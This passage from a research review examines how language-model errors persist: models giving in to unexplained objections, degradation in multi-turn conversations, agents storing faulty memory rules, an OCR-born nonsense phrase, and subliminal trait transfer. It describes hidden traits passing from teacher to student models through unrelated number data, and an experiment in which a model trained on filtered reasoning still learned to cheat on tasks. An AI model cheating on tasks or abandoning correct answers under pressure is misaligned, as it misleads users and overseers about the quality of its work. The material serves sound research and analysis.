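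So the same model can appear reluctant or quick to change its answer, depending partly on whether it is shown that answer. Gemma was also less likely to change a high-confidence answer than a low-confidence one. This is the reverse of the hypercorrection effect, but people in the hypercorrection experiments were told the right answer, while Gemma received advice that could be wrong. These rates combine right and wrong first answers, so they measure how readily Gemma switched, not how well it corrected errors.

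In a further test, Kumaran and colleagues asked the model which of two numbers was even, a question it always got right, and then replaced its answer with the wrong one. The model changed the wrong answer 74.5% of the time, compared with 8.8% for its own correct answers. So it was not just copying whatever it appeared to have said, but it still kept an obvious error about a quarter of the time.

A model's earlier answer can affect its answer to a different question. *Written Once, Read Differently* (2026) put a Yes or No in a model's own previous turn and measured how much this shifted the log-odds of its answer to a second question. The effect seems largely separate from what the model knows. Removing part of the model's internal activity eliminated at least 86% of the effect, while 16 of 19 instruction-tuned models still gave the same answers to at least 90% of questions asked on their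 own.

### When a user objects

Users often object without giving a reason. Lee (2026), in *Room to Reconsider*, had small open models answer multiple-choice questions and then told them, "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" The models could write a reply, up to a token limit, before giving a final answer.

| Model and test | Longest reply | Wrong answers corrected | Right answers abandoned | Change in accuracy |
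|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 96 | 12.3% | 8.4% | −1.3 points |
| Qwen3-4B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.2% | 13.6% | +5.7 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 96 | 21.8% | 13.0% | −2.6 points |
| Qwen3-8B, MMLU | 1,024 | 43.1% | 12.6% | +3.8 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 96 | 21.3% | 3.6% | −0.1 points |
| Qwen3-4B, ARC | 1,024 | 49.6% | 3.6% | +3.9 points |

When models gave longer replies, they corrected many more errors, but the number of right answers they abandoned changed much less. A test that allows only short replies can therefore make an error look more entrenched than it is.

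The overall effect of an objection depends on how accurate the model was to begin with:

change in accuracy = (1 − a) × c − a × k

Objections raise accuracy only if *a* is below *c* / (*c* + *k*), where *a* is the accuracy of the first answers, *c* is the share of wrong answers that the model corrects and *k* is the share of right answers that it abandons. For Qwen3-4B on MMLU with long replies, this threshold is 76%. A more accurate model has more right answers to abandon and fewer wrong answers to correct, so unexplained objections will start to lower its accuracy unless it also becomes better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

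It is unclear how much the objection contributed. The models gave their first answers without reasoning, so the reply was also their first chance to work through the question. A model given 1,024 tokens of reasoning before its first answer might have got many of the same questions right without an objection. The extra reasoning would not necessarily help with a false fact in the weights, though, since Slocum and colleagues' reasoning model kept its planted beliefs however long it reasoned.

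Lee also tried to stop the models from giving in by adding a fixed signal to their internal activity. When Qwen3-4B answered without reasoning, this reduced the share of right answers it abandoned from 6.1% to zero, but it also reduced the share of wrong answers it corrected from 13.8% to 1.5%. Making a model less likely to give in can therefore entrench its errors, at least when it answers without reasoning. None of these models had more than 8 billion parameters, and Lee used only one objection, so results may differ with larger models or reasoned objections.

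Larger models have a related weakness. *Stop Listening to Me!* (2026), which tested models including GPT-5.2 in medical dialogues, found that larger models could keep a correct answer over several turns but struggled to keep declining to answer when the user repeatedly suggested wrong answers. A model that then accepts a wrong suggestion makes an error during the conversation after first rightly giving no answer. The paper calls the general loss of performance a "conversation tax".

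### Wrong turns in long conversations

People rarely tell a chatbot everything at once, so it may guess at what they have left out. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) tested what happens when later messages fill in the gaps. They split complete task instructions into pieces and had a simulated user supply them one message at a time. One problem asks how long Jay needs to make 60 snowballs if he makes 20 an hour and 2 melt every 15 minutes. In the split version, the first message asks only how long it will be before Jay is ready for a snowball fight, and later messages add the other facts.

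The 15 models averaged about 90% with complete instructions and 65% with instructions split across messages. The relative drop, averaged across models and tasks, was 39%. When the same pieces arrived together in one message, the models kept about 95% of their performance with complete instructions, so splitting had lost little information. Laban and colleagues found that models often proposed a full solution too early, filled the gaps with assumptions and then relied too heavily on their earlier attempts.

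Laban and colleagues ran each task ten times per model. Performance in the best runs fell by only 16%, but the gap between the best and worst runs more than doubled, so much of the added error is variance rather than bias. A wrong guess can ruin one conversation and never occur in the next, so it is entrenched in that conversation but not in the model. Laban and colleagues advise users whose conversation has gone wrong to start a new one and state everything at the beginning.

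Repeating the information in the same conversation helps less. When the simulated user restated every piece in a final message, GPT-4o's score on four of the tasks rose from 59.1% to 76.6%. The model scored 90.9% when it received the same pieces in a single message with no earlier conversation. The gap of about 14 points roughly measures how much the earlier turns still lowered the score once the model had all the facts.

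In *Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation*, Liu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) attribute the drop in performance to a gap between what users mean and what models take them to mean, rather than to a lack of ability in the models. They report a method that substantially reduces the drop. An early misreading may well start the problem, but it doesn't fully explain why GPT-4o did worse after a complete restatement than with the same facts in a fresh conversation.

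More capable models were not clearly better at recovering. In the original tests, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro lost about as much performance as far smaller models. The two reasoning models did no better, and their longer replies tended to contain more assumptions. Laban's team later ran the tests on models from GPT-5 onwards. The Decoder's *Even frontier LLMs from GPT-5 onward lose up to 33% accuracy* reports that the average drop had shrunk only from 39% to 33%, though some models lost just 10% to 20% on Python tasks.

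Other tests suggest the problem is not inevitable. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) studied models that look up documents before answering. Most did worse when a question was spread over several turns, but at least one did nearly as well. With some lookup methods, combining the conversation into one question eliminated the gap. *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026) describes earlier research in which models struggled to correct themselves without outside feedback but could often fix an error once they knew where it was.

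That kind of feedback may never come. *Regression Accumulation in Multi-Turn LLM Programming Conversations* (2026) followed six models through eight-turn coding conversations in which each turn could change the requirements. Depending on the model, between 40% and 73% of tasks lost some behaviour that had worked earlier, and later turns rarely restored it. A model working on the next request is unlikely to go back and fix something it broke three turns ago unless somebody notices and complains.

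### Agents that reuse what they find and store

When a model acts as an agent, for example by searching the web, its early choices affect what it sees next, as a bandit learner's do. In *Cognitive Bias Signatures in Search-Equipped LLM Agents* (2026), ten models saw a page of search results in which one document supported a right answer and another a wrong one, and only the order of the documents varied. Nine models favoured whichever came first, by 7.6 to 66 percentage points. The result for the tenth, Anthropic's Fable, was unclear because some responses were missing. When the models received all the documents in full at the start, only one of the ten showed an effect of order.

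This may happen because agents stop looking. In 58 trials, Anthropic's Opus 5 saw the wrong document listed first but also opened the right one, and it never adopted the wrong answer. When it didn't open the right document, it adopted the wrong answer 43% of the time. The agent chose which documents to open, so the two groups of trials may have differed in other ways. Still, the errors seem to come more from missing evidence than from a refusal to change a conclusion.

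Some agents also save records of past tasks and consult them later. This lets an agent improve without changes to its weights, but it can also preserve mistakes. *How Memory Management Impacts LLM Agents* (2025) describes a cycle in which an agent retrieves a faulty record, imitates it and stores the result as another example. The study tested several ways of deciding what to store, and in every case the agent performed better when correct records replaced its own. When the researchers added errors to the starting memory of an agent called AgentDriver, its performance fell rapidly within 500 tasks.

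Many agents also turn their records into general rules. Wang, Panaganti and Zhou (2026), in *More Memory, Worse Agents*, tested whether keeping such rules helps. Their agents worked through simulated household tasks, online shopping and science experiments. One version wrote advice for each task and discarded it afterwards, but kept the raw records. Another saved the advice for later tasks. The table also includes ReAct, a standard agent that doesn't learn from earlier tasks.

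| Model and tasks | ReAct | Advice discarded | Advice saved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-4-Scout, household | 29.3% | 54.7% | 26.7% |
| Llama-4-Scout, shopping | 33.3% | 46.3% | 34.0% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, household | 70.4% | 96.0% | 92.7% |
| Qwen3-Coder-Next, shopping | 36.0% | 54.0% | 47.3% |

Saving the advice was worse in all four comparisons. With Llama, it removed nearly all the benefit of having a memory. Qwen, the stronger model, lost much less, perhaps because it wrote better rules or was better at ignoring bad ones. ExpeL, which also stores rules, fits this pattern. On the household tasks, it scored 7.2% with Llama, far below ReAct, but 88.0% with Qwen. Two models are too few to establish a trend with capability, and these scores measure overall success, not how often an agent repeats a particular mistake. Some of the harm could also come from rules that were true but did not apply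 to the new task.

Deleting a bad rule may not stop an agent from relearning it. If an agent saves the rule "bake cakes at 450°F" and follows it ten times, the records of those ten cakes remain after someone deletes the rule. The next time the agent looks for lessons in its records, it may again conclude that cakes bake at 450°F. Wang and colleagues call this *error reproduction*, and it is a form of compounding. They found associations between earlier and later rules that are consistent with it, but these do not prove that one rule caused the next.

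They also tested AutoRefine, a system that prunes and refines its stored rules. Across six settings with Llama and Qwen, it did better than plain rule storage in one, equally well in another and worse in four. AutoRefine also differs from plain storage in other ways, so the result doesn't show that pruning itself is harmful.

Feedback on results seems more useful. The version that discards its advice uses the success or failure of earlier tasks to decide whether to consult its records directly or write new advice. With Qwen, this worked better than choosing at random or always using the same kind of advice. But even this version keeps records of its failures, and those records are useful only if the agent knows that the tasks failed. An agent that never learns the outcome would be in a similar position to a model trained on its own majority answers.

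### A meaningless phrase from a bad scan

"Vegetative electron microscopy" is not a scientific method. Snoswell, Witzenberger and El Masr (2025), in *A weird phrase is plaguing scientific papers*, trace the phrase to two papers from the 1950s, printed in columns. When someone digitised them, the software joined "vegetative" in one column to "electron" in the next. Decades later, the phrase appeared in English in two Iranian papers, from 2017 and 2019, apparently as a mistranslation of "scanning electron microscopy", which is a real method. The Farsi words for "vegetative" and "scanning" differ by a single dot.

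A Russian chemist noticed the phrase in a 2022 paper. Retraction Watch's *As a nonsense phrase of shady provenance makes the rounds* reports that the publisher later retracted that paper over several concerns, including signs of compromised peer review. Another publisher, Elsevier, at first defended the phrase in a different paper as short for "electron microscopy of vegetative structures", although the paper was about cellulose made by bacteria. Elsevier eventually issued a correction. By April 2025 the phrase had appeared in 22 papers.

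Snoswell and colleagues tested whether language models had learned the phrase by giving them passages from the 1950s papers to complete. GPT-2 and BERT didn't produce it, but GPT-3 consistently did, and GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 still did. The most likely source is Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages that OpenAI had named as training data for GPT-3. The researchers concluded that the phrase may now be permanently embedded in AI systems.

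The test doesn't fully support that conclusion. A model trained on the faulty scan that completes a passage from it with "vegetative electron microscopy" has predicted the page correctly. This is good evidence that the page was in its training data, but the model might still explain, if asked, that no such method exists. The test also doesn't show that GPT-4o inherited the error from GPT-3. Each model could have learned it separately from the same web pages, which may also be one reason different companies' models make similar mistakes.

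The remedy depends on where new models learn the phrase. If each one relearns it from the web, removing the faulty pages from the training data would stop it. If they learn it from older models' outputs, the developer would have to clean those too. Freethink's *AI thinks “vegetative electron microscopy” is real — it’s not* quotes the AI researcher François Chollet, who expects this second problem to grow as training data include more model-written text.

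Snoswell and colleagues point out that simply filtering out every page that contains the phrase would also remove articles explaining the mistake. Since 2025, training data that includes the phrase is likely to include pages that call it nonsense as well as pages that use it. Newer models may therefore have learned both the phrase and the fact that it is wrong. The published tests end with GPT-4o and Claude 3.5, which are several generations old, so they don't show whether the leading models of late 2026 still produce it. A new test would need to include ordinary questions about microscopy as well as passages from the original scans.

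### Traits that pass through unrelated data

An older model can also pass a trait to a newer one through text that doesn't mention the trait, an effect called *subliminal learning*. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes the standard experiment. Researchers tell one model, the teacher, that it is obsessed with cats and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then fine-tune a second model, the student, on the numbers alone. When asked for its favourite animal, the student sometimes enthusiastically names the cat. Clarke and colleagues used the same kind of data to plant a habit of answering in German.

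A short calculation suggests why this can happen when the two models start out the same. Suppose that the teacher is the original model with a small change *d* to its weights, and that the student is an exact copy of the original. For some piece of unrelated text, let *g* be the slope of the model's output with respect to each weight. The teacher's output then differs from the student's by about g · d, the sum of the products of matching entries. One training step of size η towards the teacher's output changes the student's weights by

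η × (g · d) × g

Multiplying this step by *d* in the same way shows whether it moves the student towards the teacher. The result is η(g · d)², which is never negative. So whatever the text is about, a small step towards the teacher's output never moves the student away from the change that gave the teacher its trait. Usually the step is mostly at right angles to *d*. If *d* is (1, 0) and *g* is (0.1, 1), only about a tenth of the step's length lies in the teacher's direction. But these small movements can add up over thousands of examples.

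The calculation applies only if the teacher and student start with the same weights, since otherwise the teacher's change has no counterpart in the student. It also treats the trait as a change in weights. The cat experiment creates the trait with a prompt, so the calculation applies there only to the extent that a prompt has similar effects to a change in weights.

Experimenters have reliably produced subliminal learning in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1-class models, and have also found it in smaller open models from Alibaba and Google. The title of *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones fixed. If that is right, the effect should matter less when a developer trains the whole network.

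This route seems most relevant when a developer fine-tunes one version of a model on the outputs of another version. A new generation that starts from random weights would not meet the condition in the calculation. The experiments transferred broad traits, such as a preference for cats, and don't show that lists of numbers could pass on a specific false answer, such as 450 for cakes. A developer who trains a new model on an old one's recipes has a more obvious problem, because the recipes contain the error in plain text.

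### Why behaviour may outlast a model

*Stickiness in AI Behavioral Design*, from the research organisation Forethought, argues that the behaviour developers choose for today's models will strongly influence much more capable ones, and gives four reasons.

Errors pass to later models most directly through training data. Developers often keep an older model's successful solutions, including its reasoning, and train the next model on them. Selecting for success may not remove unwanted tendencies. In one experiment that Forethought describes, researchers told a model to look for ways to cheat on its tasks, then kept only the reasoning from attempts in which it hadn't cheated. A model trained on that reasoning still became more likely to cheat. This effect is easier to explain than the one with the lists of numbers, since the first model had openly considered cheating in its reasoning. New models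 can also learn from what people write online about older ones, although post-training probably weakens this effect.

Institutions also make a model's behaviour harder to change. A company's written rules for its models reflect agreement among many teams, and billions of conversations have already exposed most of their weaknesses, so large changes look difficult and risky. Users and outside developers get used to a model's behaviour and build software around it. Once the public expects something of AI systems, such as political impartiality, a company that abandons it will face protests.

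Forethought is mainly concerned with behaviour that companies chose on purpose, and not all of its reasons apply to errors. A company can correct a cake temperature without a committee's agreement, and the public has no attachment to 450 degrees. Forethought notes that its argument about public expectations mostly favours good behaviour. Software is a partial exception. If a recipe app subtracts 100 degrees from every cake temperature to compensate for the model's mistake, correcting the model would make the app tell people to bake at 250 instead of 350. Companies that depend on such workarounds might prefer the old error to a sudden change.

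Forethought also concedes that behaviours which are easy to notice and clearly defined are probably not hard to change, because a developer can create training data against them. Consistent with this, Souly and colleagues removed a planted behaviour by training directly against it, which they could do because they knew exactly what was wrong. Forethought expects abstract attitudes and goals to be harder to change.

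Outside the laboratory, it is harder to tell why an error disappeared. GPT-5.4's success with chains of exceptions, for instance, could have come from training on similar problems or from better general reasoning. The difference matters because a general improvement should also correct related errors that nobody has reported.

A fix may also cover only published examples. The Star's *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (2026) reports that a researcher named Heilig published details of an experiment with ChatGPT in August 2025. He later noticed that the chatbot was calling some of his test phrases a "literary experiment", and suspected that someone at OpenAI had modified it to recognise them. The model could instead have learned the phrases from his published work. Either way, his later tests included models up to GPT-5.4, and the chatbot's taste for nonsense was still causing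 concern in March 2026. A developer who retested only the published phrases could have concluded that the problem was gone.
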